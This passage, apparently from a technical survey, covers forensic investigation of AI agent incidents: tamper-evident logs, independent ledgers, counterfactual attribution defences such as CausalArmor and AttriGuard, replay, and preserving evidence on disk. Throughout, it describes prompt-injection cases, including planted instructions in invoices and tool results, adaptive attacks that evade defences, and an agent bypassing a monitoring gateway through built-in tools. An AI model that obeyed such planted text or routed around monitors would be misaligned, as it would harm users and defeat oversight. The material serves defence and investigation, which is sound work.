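Finding a violation is easier than ruling one out. Suppose an auditor is checking the claim that an agent had a grant for every email it sent. A single email disproves the claim if reliable records show that the agent sent it and a complete list of grants contains none for it. To support the claim, the auditor also needs evidence that the agent sent no emails other than those checked.

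One of Zhao's invented examples shows how an outside record can reveal a gap in a log. An agent's signed log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. This doesn't settle who was responsible. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it did not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao does not attribute the fourth email to anyone until another record identifies the sender.

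The proof assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them, and that outside writers are accurate. Allowing invented entries would only add possible histories, so clearing the agent would be no easier, but any accusation that depends on the agent's own log would be weaker.

The same reasoning applies to a suspected skill whose script could have acted without creating an entry.

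### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how far people and AI models can check the records that harnesses keep. They first had language models search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The models had to quote the code behind each verdict. None of the frameworks kept such a record. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote itself, and the other thirteen kept nothing similar. Models from two companies agreed that no framework kept a record an outsider could check this way, but people did not recheck this particular finding.

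The researchers then added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider and altered the harness to write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed the hashes from the false entries.

Records can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the harness. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also drops replies containing certain invalid arguments. The records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model were missing replies, but each still looked orderly. Among the 365 unaltered records in the study, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

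For the reading test, five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice. Eight tasks were based on real production failures, and six came from an established coding benchmark. The researchers copied 115 of the resulting records and made one edit to each copy, either removing something, changing something or adding something that never happened. The edits were subtle enough that a strong model could not reliably pick the altered copy even with the original beside it. Readers then saw one record at a time, with the test failure at the start and the code changes at the end.

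| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had a higher detection rate than Claude Sonnet 5 but raised false alarms on two in five clean records, so Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall. The models were much better at diagnosing the original fault from the records, and named it in 74% to 91% of runs. A reader can therefore explain a failure correctly and convincingly without being able to tell whether someone has changed the record.

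The models also overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. They overstated the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A stronger model might notice more of the alterations, but by Zhao's argument, no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace.

### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues had better results with a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. In their ledger, a proxy stored every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor recorded which processes started and which files changed. A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Anything only in the ledger was a possible omission from the log, and anything only in the log was a possible invention or rewrite.

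The program needs rules for dividing each log format into pieces, and exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. Its results depended partly on when the researchers wrote those rules:

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses, with some exemptions added after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
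| The other two harnesses, run later under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Without the late exemptions, the first test would have flagged 37 clean records, so the second test is much stronger evidence. The program also reported SWE-agent's dropped calls, which were real gaps.

The researchers next gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false text that the program would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line fix stopped the repeats, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

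Because the ledger had two sources, a proxy and a process monitor, it could reveal tampering that the proxy alone would have missed. In one experiment, altered software changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the log. The proxy stored the false result because that was what the model had read. But the process monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, which showed a failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

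The ledger still missed the last tool output of each run. The harness does not send that output back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy, and the monitor records only an exit code. The study covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, five harnesses and one operator. It also assumed that the operator was honest and that the harness could not write to the ledger or avoid the proxy. In the runs with fixed rules, network restrictions enforced the second assumption.

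To check the operator, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. These copies are valuable because an operator cannot edit them, but other providers may not keep any.

### Where a second writer can stand

A second writer can record only what passes through its position:

| Second writer | What it can record | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
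| Model gateway | Requests to the model and its replies | What a script or server does after the harness calls it |
| Operating-system monitor | Processes, files and connections on the user's computer | Activity on other computers |
| Authorisation server | The permissions it granted or refused | Whether the agent used them, and actions that needed no permission |
| Mail gateway | Delivered emails, with recipients and attachment hashes | Why the agent sent them, and emails that left by another route |
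| The service that receives a call | The request that arrived and the answer it returned | The agent's calls to other services |

An investigator can combine several of these. For example, comparing the recipients in the mail gateway's record with those in the model's request would have exposed postmark-mcp's hidden recipient.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing witnesses at five points: where an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers the events on its channel. If event 43 arrives right after event 41, the system can immediately raise an alarm that event 42 is missing.

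The numbering reveals gaps only on channels that a witness covers. The proposal therefore requires the operator to publish a signed list of covered and known uncovered channels before the system starts. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody collected from evidence that has disappeared. Sardianos and colleagues have designed the architecture but not yet shown how well it works in practice.

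An agent can easily bypass a witness that covers only some of its tools. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent products whose built-in command, file and web tools were still on. The model performed the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. Operators can prevent this by disabling the duplicate tools, blocking every network route except the gateway, or keeping passwords on the gateway so other routes are of little use.

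The second writer also has to be independent of the suspect. An administrator who controls the harness log and the gateway log can change both. Sardianos and colleagues argue that nobody can fully prevent this inside one organisation, but that records from different organisations can at least expose an inconsistency.

Figuera proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for every call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. Each receipt is about half a kilobyte and takes about half a millisecond to create. But services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera acknowledges that none does so yet. The owner may also receive an incomplete set. If the log's operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, all ten will verify, and nothing in them shows that the others exist.

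Receipts also depend on the honesty of the service that signs them. In Microsoft's invoice case, the validation server might have signed a truthful receipt for the request containing the invoices, but it probably would not have signed one for forwarding them to an attacker. The first receipt would still help, because the server's owner could not then deny receiving the request. The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so the investigator would need the full text from the harness or model gateway to show what the server received.

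To learn what happened inside a remote tool, an investigator has to ask the company that runs it for its records or look for effects elsewhere, such as someone later using a stolen password.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

A company may have to delete the personal data in a detailed log, at a person's request or after a fixed period, while still having to keep its logs. Deleting a whole entry breaks a hash chain just as tampering does.

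Kodathala's gateway avoids the conflict by keeping the content outside the part that the chain protects. Each row has two parts:

- the encrypted message, arguments and results
- the decision and a hash of the content, which go into the row's own hash

To delete someone's data, the gateway clears the encrypted part of the row and marks the row as redacted. The row stays in the log, and the gateway adds an entry to record the redaction. The chain still verifies because it never included the encrypted text directly. An auditor can still confirm that the gateway allowed a certain call, but can no longer read the call's arguments from the log.

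Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read it again. Destroying keys is useful when copies of the encrypted data sit in backups that are hard to reach. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues suits this method because it encrypts each event under a separate key, but it derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key. Deleting a single event's key therefore doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the key. The operator has to destroy the batch key, after first protecting the other events' keys in some other way so that those events stay readable.

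Even then, someone can recover a short message by hashing guesses until one matches the remaining hash. Times, tool names and account numbers may also still identify a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether such deletion satisfies European privacy law depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining metadata and the operator's retention policy. Nobody can remove data from a blockchain, so these risks are a good reason to put only the combined hash of a batch there.

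Second writers make deletion harder because the same email may also be in the records of the model gateway, the mail gateway and the model provider, and each copy needs its own deletion process. If a lawful copy survives, perhaps with the recipient, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the redacted row. A match shows that the copy has the same content the gateway recorded.

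## Testing which component caused an action

In the hidden-note case, the backward trace could not narrow down which part of the context led the model to email the customer list. To find out, an investigator can run a counterfactual test by removing or changing one item and checking whether the agent still sends the email.

### The leave-one-out score

A language model writes an action as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an action's tokens gives the probability of the whole action. A leave-one-out score compares that probability with and without one part of the context. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define it as:

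Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Here Y is the action, C is the full context and X is the part removed. In this invented example, Y is the email with the customer list:

| Context | Probability of the email | Score of the removed part, in natural logs |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.60 | |
| Without the user's request | 0.55 | ln 0.60 − ln 0.55 ≈ 0.09 |
| Without one tool's output, the text of the third invoice | 0.02 | ln 0.60 − ln 0.02 ≈ 3.40 |

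The invoice's score of 3.40 means it made the email 30 times as probable. The user's request made it only 1.09 times as probable. A negative score means a part made the action less likely. If removing a rule against emailing outsiders raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.80, the rule's score would be about −0.29. An investigator can also restore such a rule, if the harness dropped it during compaction, to test whether it would have prevented the email.

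The scores show that, for this model and context, the email depended heavily on the third invoice, but not that the invoice was malicious. An honest invoice would also score high for a payment to the supplier's account, because the model would have no other source for the account number.

Each score covers only the agent's last choice, so it is not a share of responsibility. The user's request may be the only reason the agent opened the invoices, but its score leaves that out because the agent had already read them by then. A low score can also be misleading if another text would have produced the same action by itself.

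### Using the score to stop an attack

CausalArmor, from February 2026, is a defence that computes these scores when an agent is about to take an action with serious effects, such as sending money or running a command. It treats each tool result as one part of the context. If a tool result scores higher than the user's request, a second model removes any instructions from that result and the agent chooses again. CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in the action so operators can use the same threshold for short and long actions.

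Companies that host models usually do not let customers compute the probability of a given action. CausalArmor therefore gets its scores from a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, which processes the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading text with planted instructions. These are the results for the benchmark's main attack:

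| Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed, without and with CausalArmor | Time on harmless tasks, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5%, 0.6% | 53.6%, 56.3% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3%, 0% | 89.4%, 82.5% | 1.27 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1%, 0.1% | 92.8%, 86.6% | 1.22 times |

In a harder test, DoomArena, an attacking model read the conversation and rewrote a shop's product database to suit it. Over 115 tasks, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew which model computes the scores could also adapt to the defence, by tuning an attack against that model or by spreading the influence over several texts so that none scores high.

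These results show that the score is a good trigger for a defence. But a defence can stop an attack by cleaning three tool results when only one was hostile, so the results do not show how often the highest-scoring text contained the planted instruction, which matters more to an investigator.

A removal test can wrongly rule out the text that caused an action, as one of the test cases shows. A user asks an agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase, and the notice contains a planted demand for a payment to "unlock" the full file. The second model removes the demand, but the agent still sends the money because its own reasoning includes the plan to pay. CausalArmor therefore also blanks out the agent's reasoning after the flagged text. Without this step, the average success rate of attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

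If an investigator removed only the notice, the payment would still happen, and the investigator might rule the notice out. The test also has to remove later text that came from the notice, such as the agent's reasoning, summaries and saved memories. The links between inputs and outputs that Shah and Kathrotia proposed would help the investigator find this text.

### Weakening outside text instead of removing it

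Removing a whole web page also removes facts that an honest action needs. AttriGuard, a defence from March 2026, keeps the facts and weakens any wording that could act as a command. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites everything the tools have returned so far. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports. For example, "send the customer list to the auditor" might become "the invoice states that the customer list should go to the auditor".
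3. The agent chooses its next action again, using the rewritten text. Its past actions stay as they were.
4. AttriGuard compares the two choices. If the same call appears in both, it goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the tool no longer appears, AttriGuard blocks the call.

Keeping the past actions fixed matters because separate runs of an agent soon diverge for reasons unrelated to the rewritten text. The method does not need probabilities, so it works with hosted models.

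None of four standard attack types succeeded against AttriGuard in 882 AgentDojo test cases with any of four models. The researchers excluded 62 cases they considered outside the method's scope, such as those where the user had told the agent to do whatever a file said. With AttriGuard, the average time per task rose from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini but fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. False alarms are more likely in long tasks because every legitimate call has to pass the comparison.

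The researchers then gave an automated attacker a description of AttriGuard, information about which calls it had blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. The attacker succeeded in four tasks with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). MELON, another defence, had stopped every standard attack in the same sample with Gemini but failed in 82% of the tasks against this attacker. Raising the limit to 500 attempts did not increase the number of successes against AttriGuard.

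All the successful attacks got the agent to visit a certain website, and the planted text only had to mention that more information was available there. Because the visit looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, it survived the rewriting. But the agent could not have known the address without the planted text, so a leave-one-out test would probably have given that text a high score. Leave-one-out measures whether a text mattered to the action, whereas AttriGuard measures whether the text worked as a command. These are the results one would expect from the two tests in three familiar cases:

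| Text | If someone removes it | If someone weakens its commands |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden note asking for the customer list | The email disappears | The email disappears |
| Honest invoice with the supplier's account number | The payment changes | The payment goes ahead |
| Fake invoice with an attacker's account number | The payment changes | The payment goes ahead |

Together, the two tests distinguish the hidden note from the honest invoice, but neither can distinguish the honest invoice from the fake one, because the agent uses both invoices in the same way.

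Neither defence tests tool descriptions, which is where the malicious instruction was in Microsoft's invoice case. CausalArmor treats them as trusted, and AttriGuard rewrites only what tools return. A forensic test should therefore also remove tool descriptions, skill instructions and saved memories. AttriGuard also rewrites all tool results together, so its verdict does not identify which tool supplied the command. An investigator could find out by rewriting one result at a time.

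### Finding the step, then the sentence

A long run may contain thousands of sentences, and removing each one in turn would take a long time. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, proposed a faster method in January 2026. It first finds the decisive step by adding the items in the record one at a time, in their original order, and measuring the probability of the final action after each. An item's gain is the increase in the log probability when it joins the context. With invented numbers, the hidden note might produce this result:

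| Item added | Probability of the harmful email | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.001 | |
| First two invoices | 0.001 | 0 |
| Third invoice | 0.50 | 6.21 |
| The agent's reasoning about the third invoice | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The third invoice has by far the largest gain, so the method goes on to score each of its sentences. It adds together two measures:

- **Drop:** how far the log probability falls when the sentence is removed. This measures whether the sentence was necessary.
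- **Hold:** the log probability with the sentence as the only context, minus the log probability with all the context up to that point. This measures whether the sentence was sufficient.

Suppose the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.001 without the note, and is 0.25 with the note alone. The drop is 6.21 and the hold is −0.69, for a total of 5.52. For a sentence about payment terms, the drop might be 0 and the probability with that sentence alone might be 0.0005, which gives a total of −6.91.

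Going through the record in order helps with the problem in the landlord case, because the planted text gets the credit when it first appears and the agent's later restatement adds little. However, if an action needs two texts together, most of the credit may go to whichever came second.

The method needs about one pass through the model for each item, plus two for each sentence in the decisive item. A run with 50 items and a decisive item of 40 sentences would take about 130 passes.

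There is little evidence for the method's accuracy. Qian and colleagues built eight agent runs with Llama 3.1 70B and asked five people to mark the sentences most likely to have led to the final action. Only sentences that all five chose counted as correct. The method's top sentence was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out, but in a test this small the difference is only a few answers. The test also measured agreement with human readers, who can miss a cause that seems implausible. It did not measure running time or include attackers who try to mislead the method.

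In one of the eight runs, the main cause was an ordinary message, which a method that looked only for hostile text would have missed. A financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 office chair. The item with the largest gain was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had helped earn $800.

### Searching a long context after an attack

Investigators often start with a wrong or harmful output and a context of tens of thousands of words. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, designed a search for this situation. Suppose the context has 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that contributed most:

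1. TracLLM divides the passages into eight groups of 25 and scores each group's contribution to the output.
2. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It splits each remaining group in half, scores the ten halves and keeps the best five.
4. It repeats this until each of the five groups contains a single passage.

TracLLM runs the search with three kinds of score and uses each passage's highest score. The first is the leave-one-out score. The second is the probability of the output when a group of passages is the only context. The third is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. To calculate it, TracLLM adds the groups in many random orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the output when added. If a hosted model does not provide probabilities, TracLLM can compare the wording of each new output with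 the original.

The main forensic experiment used 100 documents from each of three collections, with average lengths of about 10,600 to 18,400 words. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in five random places in each document and asked Llama 3.1 8B a question about it. Given the model's wrong answers, TracLLM found 77% to 84% of the malicious passages, and 94% to 98% of the passages it returned were malicious. Each search took about 6 to 11 minutes.

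When leave-one-out was used alone, only 17% to 21% of the passages it returned were malicious, because removing one copy of the instruction left other copies that still produced the wrong answer. Testing each passage as the only context was about as accurate as TracLLM in this experiment and took around five seconds. It missed most of the malicious texts in another experiment, where two texts had to work together, but it is fast enough to try first.

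Wang, Zou and colleagues also tested a healthcare agent that used 50 examples from its memory, three of them planted by an attacker. The five examples TracLLM selected included 98% to 100% of the planted ones, and removing all five reduced the attack's success rate from 74–93% to 0–7%. However, TracLLM always returns as many texts as the investigator requests, even if nobody planted any. Each list of five therefore contained at least two examples the attacker hadn't planted, and an investigator still has to read and test each one.

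Asking a model which passages it relied on is quicker, but an attacker can interfere with the answer. In one test, the share of GPT-4o's citations that pointed to malicious texts fell from 88% to 50% when researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts.

The later *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) made the search much faster by using a model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. AttnTrace averages the highest weights in each passage over random selections of the context. On one set of questions, its precision and recall were both 95%, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. It also withstood an attack optimised to evade it. But high attention to a passage does not prove that removing it would change the output, so AttnTrace is better for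 making a shortlist of passages that the investigator then tests by removal.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) looks for planted instructions without using the model that produced the output. It splits the text wherever neighbouring words differ sharply in meaning. A detector then finds the first segment at which the text up to that point appears to contain a planted instruction. PromptLocate removes that segment and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing in the remaining text. It also uses a small language model to find nearby text that does not fit the original document, since attackers often supply data along with their instructions.

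PromptLocate takes about 11 seconds per text on a modest graphics processor. On AgentDojo, 86% to 98% of the words it marked were part of the planted text, and it found 73% to 96% of the planted words. Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks to evade it, on which its score for overlap with the planted text was 0.86 to 0.96, slightly below the 0.94 to 0.98 on standard attacks.

In a forensic experiment covering 30 products, the researchers split a planted instruction across three reviews of each product and mixed these with seven genuine ones. The instruction was meant to make an AI summary complain of poor quality. Depending on the attack, PromptLocate missed 2% or 4% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged 1% or none of the genuine ones. The same detector missed 32% or 64% of the malicious reviews when it checked each review separately.

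PromptLocate found nearly all the malicious reviews, although the attacks had produced the complaint for only 30% or 57% of the products. Its result is therefore good evidence of who tried to manipulate a summary, but not of whether they succeeded. Wang, Geng and colleagues say the method does not work against texts that mislead a model with false facts, because those texts contain no instruction to detect.

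### Replaying a run

The 2025 methods mostly trace written answers from models that are now old. CausalArmor and AttriGuard apply counterfactual tests to tool calls, but they do so before the action, when the complete context is available and the agent's model is still running. They must also finish within seconds. An investigator can run hundreds of tests over several days but first has to recreate the original situation from saved records.

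| What to save | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version | Another version may react differently to the same text |
| Settings, such as the temperature, which controls randomness | They affect which of several likely actions the model takes |
| The full context, in its original order | A summary may omit the sentence that mattered |
| Every tool result | The web page or database may have changed |
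| Versions of the skills, servers and dependencies | A newer version may have different text or code |
| The harness version | It determines how the harness assembles and shortens the context |

The simplest replay covers a single decision. The investigator gives the model the saved context and records the action it chooses, without carrying it out. A replay of several steps should use the saved tool results, since live tools might send the customer list a second time. If the altered agent makes a call the original never made, there is no saved result for it. The investigator can make one up, but the rest of the run then depends partly on the made-up result.

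Even with all these records, a hosted model may answer differently when rerun. For their AttriGuard tests, He and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely token, and fixed the random seeds. They still saw occasional differences between runs, so they repeated their main experiments five times. They attributed the differences mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of the model or its infrastructure.

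Investigators should therefore report the result of a replay as a rate. Suppose the original context leads to the harmful email in 60% of reruns. If the investigator removes the invoice and reruns the agent once without getting the email, that is only weak evidence that the invoice mattered, because 40% of unaltered reruns would not produce the email either. If the invoice made no difference, the chance that five reruns would all produce no email would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

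An investigator might report that the agent sent the email in 12 of 20 reruns with the invoice and in none of 20 without it. This is strong evidence that the invoice mattered, though the true rate without it could still be as high as about 14%. If an agent takes a harmful action only 1% of the time, an investigator needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Failing to reproduce an action in a few reruns is therefore poor evidence that the log is wrong.

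### When the original model is gone

If the provider has replaced the model by the time an investigation starts, the investigator can use another model as a stand-in, as CausalArmor does for a different reason. Kim and colleagues tried stand-ins from three model families to protect an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. Those with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. They also cite earlier work in which leave-one-out scores from two models correlated at 0.94, even when one model was ten times larger than the other.

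That is encouraging, but the scores measure how each component affects the stand-in, which may differ from how it affected the original model. An investigator should first check how the stand-in responds to the full context. If it almost never takes the harmful action, its scores are weak evidence about a model that did. Similar results from several unrelated models would be stronger evidence.

An operator who already uses one of these defences can avoid part of this problem by saving the defence's results in the invocation log, including those for calls it allowed. For AttriGuard, the log would hold the rewritten text, the agent's second choice and the verdict, giving the investigator a counterfactual test run on the original model at the time of the action. For CausalArmor, the saved scores would still come from a stand-in model, but that model would have had the complete context.

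### Running suspect code in isolation

If the harm may have come through code, the investigator has to run the component itself, because changing the context cannot show what a script does after it starts. The component has to run in a virtual machine or container with no access to real data. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested suspicious skills in this way. The investigator records the files, processes and connections, and directs network requests to a fake server so that the code can continue without leaking anything.

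In the case of the compromised PDF library, the test might use the same invoice and a fake customer list in three runs:

| Script | Library | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's script | Previous release | Extracts the text and does nothing else |
| The skill's script | Suspect release | Also reads the customer list and tries to send it out |
| A short test script written by the investigator | Suspect release | Also reads the customer list and tries to send it out |

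Only the library differs between the top two runs, so the theft depends on the suspect release. The last run shows that the theft does not need the skill's script. A matching hash would link the tested library to the one on the affected computer.

Ordinary code is more predictable than a language model, so if it steals a fake password in one test run, that is strong evidence of what it can do. A run without a theft is much weaker evidence that the code is harmless. Malicious code may wait for a certain date, stop when it detects a test environment, depend on a server that the attacker has since shut down or, as in LiteLLM 1.82.7, run only when a program loads one part of the library. A test should copy the conditions of the incident as closely as possible, including the date and how the program used the component. The investigator should also read the code.

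An investigator cannot run these tests on an MCP server hosted on another company's computer unless that company provides a copy. The investigator can instead send the server a fake record containing a unique email address and watch for messages to that address, but the server's owner may have restored a harmless version since the incident.

Some cases need both kinds of test. Suppose a compromised PDF library adds a hidden instruction to the text it extracts from a legitimate invoice. A leave-one-out test would correctly find that the extracted text caused the harmful email, and an investigator might then blame the supplier. Running the script in isolation on the original PDF, with both the previous and suspect releases of the library, would show that the library added the instruction.

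## Collecting and reading evidence after an incident

To test the compromised PDF library, an investigator needs the original invoice, the library release that ran and the text the model read. By the time someone reports a harm, an automatic update may have replaced the library and the harness may have deleted part of its log. Investigators therefore start by saving records, before they know which ones will matter.

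### The order of an investigation

In the case where a hidden note in an invoice led an agent to email a customer list, an investigator would:

1. **Preserve what disappears first.** Stop the agent from acting, but copy its memory, logs and temporary files before restarting or updating anything. Hash each copy, and note who took it and when.
2. **Establish the versions.** Identify the exact model, harness, skills, servers and libraries from hashes and lockfiles.
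3. **Build a timeline.** Put the entries from the harness, the operating system and the mail gateway in one order, allowing for differences between their clocks.
4. **Match the sources.** Find each important event in every record that should contain it, and list the events that appear in only one.
5. **Test the explanations.** Write down every plausible cause, including a mistake by the model, and replay the decision with each suspect removed.
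6. **Report confidence claim by claim.** A single verdict for the whole incident would hide the weak links.

A report on this case might grade its claims as follows, using the invented rerun figures from earlier:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed the customer list to an outside address | The harness log and the mail gateway agree | High |
| The hidden note was in the context | The harness saved the full context | High |
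| The invoice led the agent to send the email | The agent sent it in 12 of 20 reruns with the invoice and in none of 20 without it | High if the reruns used the original model, lower with a stand-in |
| The supplier wrote the note | The invoice came from the supplier's email account | Low, because someone may have taken over the account |

Investigators of ordinary computer break-ins already collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt this rule to AI systems and rank nine kinds of evidence, from the quickest to disappear to the most stable:

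| Rank | Evidence | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | Very low, because new requests overwrite it |
| 2 | The context sent to the model | Low, unless someone logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Depends on a capture program running at the time |
| 4 | Memory of the computer that runs the harness | Possible in principle, though few tools can interpret it |
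| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Good, if logging was on |
| 6 | Document stores that the agent searches | Good, but their contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved records of actions, and the agent's own memory | Good, if the harness keeps them |
| 8 | The model's weights, the numbers that training produces | Good for whoever holds the model |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Good for the developer, poor for everyone else |

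The ranking does not list installed skills, plugins and package caches separately. If an investigator suspects an extension, it makes sense to first save any web page the extension relies on, then copy the skills, plugins and caches along with the logs.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that evidence near the top of the list is usually gone unless someone had set up recording beforehand. They note that the evidence near the bottom lasts and may explain the most about a faulty model, but the people first harmed can seldom get it.

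### What a provider, a firm and an outsider can each conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model, from August 2026, groups investigations by what the investigator can access. White-box access includes the AI model's weights and training data. Grey-box access covers a deployed system's prompts, logs, tool calls and document stores, but not the AI model's internals. With black-box access, an investigator has only inputs, outputs, their timing and whatever other parties choose to hand over.

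They illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, a planted instruction, a model update or a weakness in the checks on tool use.

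| | Model provider | Deploying firm | Outside regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical access | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
| What it collects | Weights, training data and settings | Prompts, logs, customer history, documents, tool calls and policy checks | Reported outputs, and whatever the firm supplies |
| What it preserves | Signed copies of the weights and data | Dated copies of the documents and logs | Transcripts and reported version names |
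| How it tests causes | Traces the behaviour to training examples | Replays the case with the parts it controls | Probes a stand-in model |
| What it concludes | Poisoned training examples caused the steering | The corrupted document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | The assistant behaved harmfully again and again, for unknown reasons |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

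The regulator's task is harder if the provider has updated the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped record that anyone can verify, linking an action to the exact model, settings and documents behind it. Without one, an outsider has to assume that the model available today is the one that caused the harm. A firm that deploys a hosted model has the same problem when it tries to replay a decision.

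The confidence levels in this example depend on the fault being inside the model. If the fault were in the compromised PDF library, the deploying firm would have the best evidence, because the library and its activity records are on the firm's computers. The model provider would see only a request to run a script and the text that came back. If a remote MCP server were suspected, the company running it would have the best evidence, but the process model has no column for that company.

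Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that investigators often have access to only some of the evidence, such as the logs but not the standing instructions, or the weights but not the training data. They present the procedure as an initial framework that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations. It has a useful safeguard in that its possible causes include a model that worked as designed and still produced a harmful output.

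### What OpenClaw leaves on a disk

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what an investigator can recover from a computer that runs OpenClaw, the agent in the four Agent-BOM scenarios. They ran version 2026.2.2-3 on Debian Linux 13 in a virtual machine.

They first read the source code to learn where the program stores its data. Then they carried out one action at a time, such as installing the program or sending the agent a request, and copied the whole disk after each. They compared each copy with the previous one to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out background activity and inspected the remaining files by hand. Investigators can use the resulting catalogue to decide where to look on a real computer, which has no earlier disk copy for comparison.

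Most of the traces are in one hidden folder. Gruber and Hilgert sort them into five groups:

| Group | Question | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How did the agent arrive at an action? | The model's reasoning, or a summary of it |
| Identity and configuration | What was the agent able to do? | Model settings, permissions, skills, and backups of older settings |
| Knowledge | What had the agent learned? | Daily notes, long-term memory, a profile of the user |
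| Communication | Who sent which message, and how? | Telegram and WhatsApp settings, messages, attachments |
| Actions | What did the agent do? | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks, sub-agent runs |

The session transcript is the richest source of evidence, with messages, reasoning and tool calls in one file. It often remains after a user deletes the session, because OpenClaw renames the file and removes it from the session list but leaves it on the disk.

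The role labels in transcripts can still mislead an investigator. When the main agent gives a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript lists the instructions under the role "user", so someone who reads only that file might attribute them to a person. The main agent's transcript shows where they came from, because it records the request to start the sub-agent. A transcript is also poor evidence of what the human user knew. It contains more than they saw, because OpenClaw hides tool details from them and, with some models, the reasoning.

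The same request can leave different traces on different runs. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties, so an investigator who finds no scheduled task cannot conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. But settings files, stored passwords and the folder layout stayed the same from run to run.

### Matching a call across two records

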